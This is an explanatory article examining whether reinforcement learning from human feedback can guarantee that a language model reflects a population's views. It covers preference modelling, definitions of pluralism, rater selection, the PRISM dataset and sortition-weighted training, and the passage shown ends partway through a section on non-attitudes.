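# Can reinforcement learning from human feedback guarantee whose views a language model's responses reflect?

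## How human feedback trains a model, and what a guarantee about viewpoints would say

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's choices between responses. Raters read two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a scoring model to those choices, then train the language model to write responses that score well. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Developers have since used it to train other models, including Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and NVIDIA's Nemotron (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

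The people who provide the training signal have some influence over what the model writes. This hardly matters for arithmetic, but it might matter a good deal when the question is whether a city should close more of its streets to cars, since residents disagree and a chatbot's answer can lean towards some of them. A developer might hope that recruiting raters who resemble the public will make the model's responses reflect the public's views. Whether RLHF can guarantee that result depends on how the training works and on what exactly is being guaranteed.

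### From prompts to preference data

RLHF starts from a language model that developers have already trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Such a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B in this raw state is given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then rambles about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had RLHF and other later training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

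The standard method comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on its earlier model GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers, so that it learned to follow instructions. A model at this stage usually serves as the reference model, a fixed starting point that later training keeps the new model close to.

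Next, the contractors acted as raters. The team had its models respond to 33,000 prompts, some from customers of OpenAI's programming interface and some written by the contractors. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise choices, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Raters had instructions to work out what the author of the prompt wanted and to take account of truthfulness and possible harm.

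Matters of opinion made up a small part of this material. When the contractors sorted the prompts by use, 45.6 percent were requests for a piece of text, 12.4 percent were open questions and 11.2 percent were requests for ideas. Controversial topics came up occasionally. Even so, two raters agreed on which response was better in only 72.6 percent of cases.

This stage produces the preference data, a long list of records that each contain a prompt, the response a rater preferred and the one the rater rejected.

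### From choices to scores

No group of raters could judge every response a model writes during training, so developers build a reward model to do it in their place. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), replacing the part that picks the next token with one that outputs a score.

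The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how people choose. Under it, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the person prefers $y_1$. The term $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $e$ is a constant, approximately 2.718. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

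To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Write $y_w$ for the response that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. Each record then adds this amount to the loss, the total that the fitting tries to make small:

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right)}}$$

The amount is close to zero when the winner already scores far above the loser, and it grows when the order is wrong. Suppose there are only two responses, one for car-free streets and one against, and 70 of 100 raters prefer the one in favour. The loss is then lowest when the scores are about 0.85 apart, because $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and that gap corresponds to a 70 percent chance that the response in favour is preferred. The 30 raters who disagreed make the gap smaller, but this is their only effect, since neither formula has a term for who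 made a choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, therefore treat the fitting as a way of merging preferences, with a voting rule built into it.

In practice, reward models match their raters' choices only loosely. In one experiment, Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the raters who had supplied the training data 72.4 percent of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

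### Training against the score

The last stage needs new prompts but no new choices. For InstructGPT it used 31,000 customer prompts. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, in this case) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score alone would be a poor guide. Training could push the model towards kinds of text that the preference data never covered and on which the reward model is inaccurate, or towards a single high-scoring answer to each prompt. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual objective, which in slightly rearranged form is:

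$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the language model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes response $y$ to prompt $x$; $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. $D$ is the collection of training prompts. Each $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, the outer one over prompts from $D$ and the inner one over responses that the model writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another: the average of $\log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ over the new model's responses, which is zero when the two models agree. The number $\beta$ sets the price of distance. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting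 point and a small one lets it pursue the score. (Halpern and colleagues put $1/\beta$ where this formula has $\beta$, so in their notation a large value has the opposite effect.)

If training reached the exact optimum of this objective, the resulting model $\pi^*$ would have a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal model multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, and $Z(x)$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. The scores of the two responses about car-free streets are 0.85 points apart. If the reference model writes each of them half the time, then with $\beta = 1$ the optimal model writes the favourable response 70 percent of the time, the same as the share of raters who chose it. With $\beta = 0.1$ it writes that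 response more than 99.9 percent of the time, although the raters' choices are the same. How often a model's responses express a view therefore depends on the score, on how often the reference model already expressed that view, and on the developer's choice of $\beta$.

The procedure works well, judged by raters' preferences. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, raters preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has the same 175 billion parameters, 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the responses of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3's.

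Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the formula for the optimal model to give the score in terms of the model's probabilities: $r(x,y) = \beta \log\left(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference in scores, which is all the Bradley–Terry formula uses. Developers can therefore put the language model's probabilities into the loss and train on the preference data directly. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, this removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning step. DPO still uses the same preference data and the Bradley–Terry assumption, with the score now implicit in the language model. An argument about viewpoints that rests on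 either of them therefore applies to DPO as much as to RLHF in the strict sense.

In 2025 and 2026 developers combine preference training with several other stages. Lambert lists supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics problems. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1 was trained with a long period of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then a final round that mixed checkable rewards with reward models for general preferences. Some developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into one model; DeepSeek V4 combines more than ten. The developers of the most complex models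 have not published their full recipes. Lambert also reports that in most popular datasets for DPO and similar methods, another language model now picks the winning response. So a claim about whose views RLHF passes on concerns only one part of a current model's training, and it holds only to the extent that people chose the winning responses.

### Three ways to reflect a divided public

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine a city whose residents disagree about car-free streets. Half want a broad expansion, 30 percent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep current access for cars. They use the example to distinguish three ways a model could handle the disagreement, each of which could be described in ordinary speech as reflecting the residents' views. The definitions come from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in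 *Position*, who wanted to give "pluralism" in AI a testable meaning.

Under Overton pluralism, a response sets out the range of reasonable views on a question. Asked about car-free streets, the model would describe all three positions in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The share of people who hold a view matters here only in deciding whether to include it. A view with 20 percent support would presumably be included, but someone has to decide about a view with 2 percent. A badly chosen range creates false balance by presenting a fringe position as equal to a mainstream one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that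 a response could state how much support each view has, though they add that the language models of the time were bad at this.

Distributional pluralism concerns many answers to the same question. Over repeated sampling, the model gives each answer as often as the target population does. If someone put the question to it 1,000 times, it would recommend broad expansion about 500 times, expansion with exemptions about 300 times and the present arrangement about 200 times. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

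$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $P_M$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, $P_H$ is the share of people who give it, and $g$ names the people in question. A resident who asks once gets one position, and one resident in five would hear only that the city should leave things as they are. That is what a researcher wants from a model that simulates a survey, but it can be plainly wrong elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a model should know of a misconception that half of all people share, yet should not assert it in half of its answers. There is a practical difficulty as well, which Sorensen and colleagues raise: for many open-ended questions it is unclear whether any data exist on how often people would give each answer.

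Steerable pluralism means the model answers faithfully from a perspective someone has told it to take. In Wu and Bodhwani's version, a user asks the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, and the test is whether the response explains and follows that priority coherently. This test doesn't use the split of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Someone still has to decide which perspectives are available, and a broad label such as a nationality can lead the model to stereotype the people it covers.

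A model can meet one of these definitions and fail another. If it lists all three positions in every answer, it satisfies Overton pluralism, but its answers never vary, so their frequencies cannot match the share of residents who hold each position. A model that always recommends broad expansion, whatever perspective the user asks for, gives the view held by the largest group of residents but meets none of the three definitions.

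### What a guarantee has to name

The claim "this model reflects the views of the public" is too vague to be true or false. Choosing one of the three meanings of "reflect" makes it more precise, but a guarantee must also specify a target population, a tolerance, and whether it holds on average or for each prompt.

The target population might be the adults of the city, the adults of the country or the chatbot's users, and the share of people holding each view will differ between them. It also matters whether the guarantee covers groups within the population. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size and a question with two options. Option A is favoured by 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. A model that swaps the groups is off by 60 percentage points for each, but its answers averaged over both groups split evenly between the options, as the population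 does. This model would meet a guarantee about the whole population, so that guarantee would not help anyone who needed accurate answers for either group.

A guarantee needs a tolerance because no trained model will match a population exactly. For distributional pluralism, one common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the model's shares and the population's. A model that answers 70, 20 and 10 percent where the residents answer 50, 30 and 20 is off by 20 points. One that always recommends broad expansion is off by 50. The population's shares are also estimates. A simple random sample of 1,000 residents can estimate a 50 percent share only to within about 3 points either way, so a guarantee with a much tighter tolerance would be hard to check against such a survey. The other two meanings need different kinds of tolerance, such as how many reasonable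 views a response may leave out, or how often a judge may find a response unfaithful to its assigned perspective.

That leaves the scope. Let $d(x)$ be the gap between model and population on prompt $x$, by whatever measure suits the chosen meaning, and let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance. An average guarantee and a per-prompt guarantee then read as follows:

$$\text{average:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[d(x)] \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{per prompt:}\quad d(x) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } x$$

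The average version depends on the collection of prompts $D$, so whoever offers it has to specify $D$. It also permits large errors on individual prompts. If a model matches the population exactly on 99 prompts and misses by 50 points on the hundredth, its average gap is half a point. Only a per-prompt guarantee covers the answer to someone's single question about car-free streets. RLHF itself works on averages, since its training objective adds up reward and penalty over all the prompts in $D$.

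A guarantee would also follow from how the developers trained the model, so they could give it before anyone looked at the model's answers, and it would cover questions that are not in any survey. Comparing a finished model's answers with a survey can show only that they match on the questions in that survey.

### The argument in four premises

The developers of InstructGPT claimed nothing of the kind. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", by which they meant mostly their raters and themselves. Getting from there to a promise about a whole population takes an argument, and the natural one follows the stages of training:

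1. The raters stand for the population. For any two candidate responses, the share of raters who prefer one of them is close to the share of the target population who would.
2. Their choices record their views. When a rater picks one response over another on a contested question, the choice shows where that rater stands on the question.
3. The merged score keeps those views. Once the reward model has turned many people's choices into one number per response, the numbers still contain whatever the chosen meaning of "reflect" requires. For distributional pluralism, that would be the split of 50, 30 and 20 percent.
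4. The trained model carries the result to every prompt. Training against the score produces a model whose responses reflect the population within the tolerance, both on prompts that raters saw and on prompts that they did not.

If all four hold, the model's responses to every prompt reflect the views of the target population. An average guarantee requires less at the last step, where the result has to hold only over the prompts taken together.

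Merging and training are separate premises because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, people interact with the language model and never with the reward model. A reward model that merges preferences in a desirable way can still lead to a language model that lacks the desirable property. They also note that preference data cover only a sparse set of cases, so training has to generalise from the responses that raters compared to other responses, from the training prompts to other prompts, and from the raters to a wider population of users. Generalising to other people depends on the premise about who the raters are, while generalising to new responses and prompts depends on the premise about every prompt.

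The argument needs all four premises. If one is false, the model might still represent everyone accurately. Its answers on car-free streets could come out at 50, 30 and 20 percent by luck or because the reference model already answered that way, but RLHF would not have guaranteed it.

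## Whether the people who give feedback represent the population

The first premise is that the raters represent the target population. A developer has reason to aim for this only if the raters' job is to represent other people's views, and raters often have a different job.

### Three roles for raters

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to decide, and designers can overrule any choice they disagree with. Under evidence, raters supply information the designers lack, either about facts, such as whether a medication dose is right, or about the community, such as whether people find a certain word offensive. Under authority, raters have some right to settle how the model behaves because they represent the people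 it affects. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. Its decisions give the designers a reason to act even where no correct answer exists, if the group is a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to defer to it.

These jobs call for different people, and they give different meanings to a split vote:

| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | What disagreement among raters means |
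|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Error or noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Some raters are probably mistaken |
| Evidence about the public's views | A representative group, or people who are good at judging what the public thinks | Information about how the public divides |
| Authority | A random, representative group | A real conflict that needs a fair procedure |

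In the example of the 100 raters, 70 preferred a response in favour of car-free streets. If the designers favour car-free streets and want raters to extend the designers' own judgment, the other 30 made mistakes, and the designers might correct or drop those raters. If the raters supply evidence about the public's views, the 30 percent is part of the finding, and dropping those raters would destroy it. Developers often check quality by comparing raters' choices with answers the designers wrote, or by measuring how often raters agree with one another. Coyne advises against both checks when raters hold authority or give evidence about the public's views.

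The wording of the task also affects whose views the ratings reflect. Raters asked which response best fits company policy have to apply the designers' judgment, while raters asked whether most people would find a response offensive have to guess what the public thinks. Many instructions are vaguer. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to make sure that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, personal conviction or community standards. Different raters may then be answering different questions, and the preference data will mix their answers.

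A company that promises to reflect the public's views needs raters who have authority or who provide evidence of those views. Choosing raters because they agree with the designers is incompatible with both roles. Coyne worries that a company could advertise public input while still selecting and correcting raters to suit itself. The public would then seem responsible for harmful responses, even though the company had kept control. Coyne would let designers decide for themselves whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, but thinks they should seek binding input from the community on whether it should take a stance on a politically controversial question.

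### The raters behind InstructGPT

By this classification, the 2022 InstructGPT project used its raters for extension. Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. They used a screening test to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful responses, but they also compared each applicant's judgments with their own. According to Coyne, 75 percent agreement was a soft cut-off. The contractors could take difficult cases to the researchers in a shared chat room. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and, by proxy, to OpenAI's.

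The InstructGPT team did check whether the result depended on these particular contractors. A second group, which took no screening test and produced no training data, also preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's by a wide margin. The team also divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. The models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of the choices made by the group left out of training, against 72.4 percent for the groups included in it. Preferences therefore carried over well from some contractors to others, but this is weak evidence about the public. All the contractors came from the same two suppliers, more than 96 percent of the material was in English, and few prompts touched on matters of opinion, so a conservative and a socialist might well choose alike on most of them.

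*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports a voluntary demographic survey that 21 of the project's raters answered. They varied in age, nationality and education but were more likely to be White and American.

Groups this small would be a problem even with perfect recruitment. If 40 people were a simple random sample of a population split evenly on some question, the share of them on one side could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low.

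### PRISM, a dataset that records who the raters are

Testing the first premise requires preference data that include information about the raters, and most public datasets have none. For *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to fill this gap by recruiting 1,500 people born in 75 countries and linking everything each person did to a pseudonymous profile.

Participants took part in November and December 2023, spent 70 minutes on average, and were paid £9 an hour. They began with a survey about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, command of English, and countries of birth and residence. They also described their values in their own words, said how they thought a language model should behave, and reported how much they used such models.

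Nearly all PRISM participants went on to talk with language models. Each was asked to hold six conversations: two on anything, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something people in their community would disagree about. The participant wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four responses, each from a different model, and rated every response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The conversation then continued with the model they had rated highest. Many of the 8,011 conversations, which involved 21 models, concern abortion, religion, elections or the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The PRISM data therefore cover contested public questions much more than the InstructGPT data did.

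Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. For most of the world, they opened 33 separate country studies and spread the places about evenly across regions. This made the pool diverse but not representative, which would require each group's share of the pool to match its share of the population. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they sought representative samples, with at least 300 places in each country and samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender.

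The two national samples are representative in a limited sense, and Kirk and colleagues do not claim more. After collecting the data, they still found some skew relative to recent census figures and partly corrected it. They set no quotas for religion, education or income. All participants did paid online tasks in English, and the full pool leans towards White, Western and educated people. Some of the regional labels are also broader than the groups they describe. For example, 94 percent of the participants from the Middle East came from Israel.

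A model's ranking can depend on who rates it. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by all participants' ratings, then by the ratings from one region at a time. PaLM 2, a Google model, fell four places when they counted only participants born in the United States, and Mistral 7B rose seven places when they counted only those born in Africa. The choice of individuals also mattered, because the middle of the ranking changed across repeated random samples of 100 participants.

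In a further exercise, a small group picked the model it liked best, and this choice was compared with how the rest of the US sample had rated that model. Larger groups tended to make choices that suited the whole sample better. A group of 100 men made worse choices for everyone else, and for the sample as a whole, than 100 people drawn from the full sample. The choices of 100 White participants did at least as well for the sample on average but left non-White participants worse off, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed. The exercise is limited because the groups chose among finished models and did not train one. People also chose their own topics, so some of the difference between groups may come from what they talked about.

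### Choosing raters by lottery

If a pool has too many graduates and too few retired people, a developer can correct the imbalance afterwards. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied sortition to the PRISM participants, with adults in the United States as the target population. Sortition is a lottery with quotas that make the panel resemble the population, and organisers of citizens' assemblies often use it to choose members.

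The team set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Most of the targets came from the US Census Bureau, and those for religion came from the Pew Research Center. Each category had to come within a tenth of its target, so a category with 50 percent of the population had to make up between 45 and 55 percent of the panel. There was no quota for people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say". The largest panel the team could draw from the pool under these rules had 145 members.

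Many panels of 145 satisfy the quotas. The lottery assigns each panel a probability, and these probabilities determine each rater's chance of being selected. The LEXIMIN algorithm picks the lottery that makes the smallest of these chances as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Raters with the same seven attributes always have the same chance.

For example, suppose that half of a city's adults have a degree, but a pool of ten raters contains eight graduates and only two people without a degree. To match the city, a panel of four must have two of each. Both non-graduates are therefore on every panel, while the eight graduates compete for the other two places, so each has a 1/4 chance of being chosen.

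Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. The Hard Panel is a single panel of 145 raters drawn by the lottery, and training uses only their choices, which cover 5,737 pairs of responses. The Soft Panel keeps all 1,394 raters who supplied usable preferences, with 57,750 pairs, and weights each rater by their chance of selection. In both versions, judging more pairs does not give a rater more weight.

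The two objectives are closely related. Let $L_i$ be the average loss on the choices of rater $i$, meaning how badly the model currently fits them. Let $\pi_i$ be that rater's chance of selection (the symbol has nothing to do with the language model $\pi$ of the training formula). Write $k$ for the size of the panel and $n$ for the size of the pool. The loss for a particular panel $S$ is the average over its members, and the average of that loss over the lottery is

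$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i L_i$$

Rater $i$ contributes $L_i/k$ when they are on the panel and nothing otherwise. They are on the panel with probability $\pi_i$, so their expected contribution is $\pi_i L_i/k$. Summing over raters gives the right-hand side, which is the Soft Panel's loss. In the small case, each non-graduate has a weight of 1/4 and each graduate a weight of 1/16, so each group has half the total weight, as it does in the city. If all ten raters counted equally, the non-graduates would have a fifth of the weight.

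The equality applies to the loss for one fixed model. Training on the Soft Panel's loss will not generally produce the average of the models trained on separate panels, but it does remove the effect of chance in drawing a single panel.

### What the panels achieved

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models of three sizes, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For comparison they trained on the full pool without weights and on PRISM's own US sample. They tested the results against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had drawn up and voted on for an earlier study. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle. It then ranked the five models' responses to all 3,000 questions, five times over and in shuffled order. The order of the 8-billion-parameter models was as follows:

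| Place | Training data | Raters | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 |
| 2 | PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 |
| 3 | Soft Panel (weighted) | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| 4 | Full pool (unweighted) | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| 5 | No preference training | none | none |

GPT-5.2 ranked the Hard Panel model's response above the full-pool model's 61.8 percent of the time, and the Soft Panel model's above it 52.0 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 50.6 to 53.4). Equally good models would each win half the time, so the Hard Panel model has a clear advantage over the full-pool model and the Soft Panel model has a slight one. The order was the same at all three sizes.

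The more representative panel may not be the reason its model was more representative, because the order in the table also follows the amount of data, with the smallest dataset first. All the models had the same number of training steps, so the Hard Panel model was trained on each of its pairs about 20 times on average, and the full-pool model on each of its pairs twice. The models trained on less data had also moved further from their starting point. When the researchers retrained those models with fewer steps to even this out, the order held, though the gaps narrowed somewhat. That makes extra training a less likely explanation. A more direct check would be to train a model on feedback from 145 raters drawn from the pool at random, without quotas, but none of the five models was trained this way.

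The Soft Panel comparison avoids this problem because both models used the same pairs. But the Soft Panel differs from the full pool in two ways. It weights raters by the lottery, and before that weighting it counts every rater equally, whereas in the full pool a rater with more pairs counts for more. Some of the small gain could come from counting raters equally.

The data are also somewhat noisy. Sana and colleagues counted any difference between two ratings as a preference, even a single point on the slider. Kirk and colleagues had found that when the same person rated an identical response to an identical prompt more than once, the ratings differed by 5.8 points on average. They recommended treating gaps below a threshold of 5 to 10 points as ties.

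*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later version of the sortition study for the machine learning conference ICML, adds a second preference dataset and finds that the correction is useful but that its benefit depends on the dataset. The Hard Panel still did best on PRISM, but the Soft Panel became more competitive where picking a panel meant throwing away a lot of higher-quality data. Any developer who uses quotas will face this trade-off, because the raters who make a pool more representative are not necessarily the ones who rate most carefully.

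### Whether the panel stood for Americans

Only 56 of the Hard Panel's 145 members were in the United States. Another 27 were in the United Kingdom, and the rest were elsewhere. Sana and colleagues describe recruiting outside the United States as a practical compromise, because the pool of US participants was too small. The quotas made the panel resemble the US population on seven attributes, but a married Protestant graduate in Leeds counts toward the same quotas as one in Ohio, and the two may have different opinions about guns or health insurance.

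This is more puzzling because the panel beat PRISM's own US sample, winning 57.6 percent of the comparisons. If the test rewarded closeness to American opinion, one would expect a sample of people in the United States to do better. Sana and colleagues suggest that the lottery may cover scarce kinds of people better or dilute the influence of idiosyncratic raters, but they leave this to later work. The test itself may also help explain the result, since GPT-5.2 judged how well responses fitted 75 general principles, and a response can fit a principle well without resembling what most Americans would say.

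GPT-5.2, the AI judge, gave repeated rankings that agreed well with one another, and it only mildly favoured longer responses, but no people checked whether its rankings matched those of the public. A win rate also doesn't measure the gap $d(x)$ that a guarantee would have to bound. A model could win 61.8 percent of its comparisons and still give the majority's view on car-free streets every time.

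A panel can meet the quotas and still not represent the population, because each quota covers only one attribute. If half the panel must be women and half must be graduates, a panel with equal numbers of women with degrees and men without them meets both quotas, although the population may have many male graduates and many women without degrees. Quotas on combinations of attributes would prevent this, but seven attributes produce thousands of combinations, too many for a pool of 1,394 people to fill.

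Even recruiting raters with the right combinations of demographic traits would not be enough to represent the population's views, because people in the same category differ a good deal from one another. Kirk and colleagues found that group membership explained part of what participants talked about and which models they preferred, but that much of the variation was individual. The idea behind demographic quotas, that people's circumstances shape their views, is still partly right. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, Barman, Lohse and de Regt draw on the philosophy of science to argue that perspectives differ systematically with gender, class and ethnicity, so a homogeneous group of raters will share blind spots.

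A little algebra shows what weighting can correct. Divide the population into groups, and let $p_g$ be the share of the population in group $g$. Let $s_g$ be the share of that group who prefer a given response, and $\hat{s}_g$ the share among the raters who belong to it. If the weights give every group its correct size, the remaining error is

$$\sum_g p_g\,(\hat{s}_g - s_g)$$

Weighting removes the error caused by too many raters from one group, but not the error caused by raters who differ from the rest of their group.

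Suppose that 80 percent of the city's graduates and 40 percent of its other adults prefer the response in favour of car-free streets. The two groups are equally large, so the true figure is 60 percent. A pool with four graduates to every non-graduate would give a figure of 72 percent. Weighting would correct this to 60, as long as the raters in each group are typical of it. Now suppose that the non-graduates in the pool are people who work online from home and seldom drive, and that 60 percent of them prefer the response. The unweighted figure is then 76 percent and the weighted one 70. Weighting reduces the error from 16 points to 10, but nothing in the demographic data would reveal the remaining error.

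The online workers who give feedback, in PRISM or any other pool, may not represent the population. Kirk and colleagues warn that their national samples are too small to be representative on features the researchers did not measure, and that online workers have their own reasons for taking part. Sana and colleagues call quotas imperfect proxies for values.

These pools also fall short of the first premise, which is about the share of raters who prefer one response to another. In PRISM most people wrote their own prompts, so usually only one person judged any particular pair of responses. Fourteen participants asked, in almost the same words, what the model thought about abortion, but this was one of the largest groups to share a question, apart from greetings such as "Hello". The 145 members of the Hard Panel supplied about 40 pairs each, but they mostly judged responses to their own prompts.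 The panel can therefore resemble the population across the whole collection, even though the judgments on a single prompt usually come from one person.

A large random sample of the population, with few refusals and everyone judging the same responses, would satisfy the first premise for those responses to within sampling error. None of these pools is close to that. Even a perfect random draw of 145 people would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Sortition can reduce a pool's known imbalances, but it can't support a guarantee about the population outside the pool.

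### Deciding whose preferences to collect

Selection and weighting both apply to choices that people have already made. A developer who is still collecting data can instead decide whom to ask next. This decision now matters in practice because many developers use a language model to predict most of the preferences and can afford human answers for only some. The model's predictions may be accurate for some people and inaccurate for others.

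Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a rule for spending a limited budget of questions. A base model first guesses every person's choice in every comparison. For each person $i$, the accuracy score $U_i$ is one minus the average squared error of these guesses, and a comparison that the person has answered counts as free of error. The method then repeatedly picks the question with the largest estimated benefit to society as a whole, which is roughly

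$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\; w_i\; (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the expected error in the guess about person $i$ on comparison $j$, which the method estimates using three other language models. $M$ is the number of comparisons per person, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant, set to 0.5 in the experiments. The developer chooses $w_i$ and $\rho$. The weight $w_i$ is larger for people the application is especially meant to serve, and $\rho$ sets how much extra attention goes to people whom the data currently represent badly. With $\rho = 1$ they get no extra attention, and only the expected error and the weight matter. With $\rho = -5$, removing a given amount of error for someone whose score is 0.77 counts about 1.8 times as much as removing it for someone whose score is 0.90.

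These choices can conflict. Ding and colleagues prove that maximising average accuracy can leave a group far below its acceptable minimum, even when the budget was enough to bring every group up to its own. In their experiments, they picked a tenth of the people at random and doubled their weight, with $\rho = 1$ and enough budget to ask about a fifth of all comparisons. Accuracy for the favoured tenth rose by 9 to 10 percentage points. This group received more than a third of the questions, and accuracy fell both on average and for the people whom the data represented worst. When they also set $\rho$ to $-5$, the favoured group gained about 4 points compared with treating everyone alike, and the average fell by at most 0.2.

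Most of this disappeared once a model had been trained on the data, so the decision about whom to favour made little difference to the model. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied the priorities, the trained models' accuracy in predicting people's preferences differed by at most 0.13 percentage points between settings, whether measured for the favoured group, for the worst-served people or on average. Picking questions by expected benefit improved accuracy slightly, by at least 0.37 points over picking them at random.

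The experiments that included training also used synthetic profiles and preferences, and asking a question meant looking up an answer already in the dataset. Only the tests of the collection stage used real survey responses. The method needs a profile of each person before it can decide what to ask them, so it can't make up for people who never joined the pool.

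## Whether choices between responses record people's views

Even a perfectly representative group of raters would supply only choices between responses. The second premise is that these choices record the raters' views. A choice can fail to do so because the rater has no settled view, or because none of the responses offered expresses the rater's view.

Raters also judge a response as a whole, not only the position it takes. A resident who opposes car-free streets may well pick a clear argument for them over a rambling one against them. The preference data would then show the same choice that a supporter would have made.

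### Answers without settled opinions

People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers barely predicted their own answers months later. Other researchers found that offering "I don't know" as an answer can dramatically change a survey's results.

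A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. People react differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent mortality rate, although both describe the same outcome. They may also choose one option and then give the rejected one a higher score.

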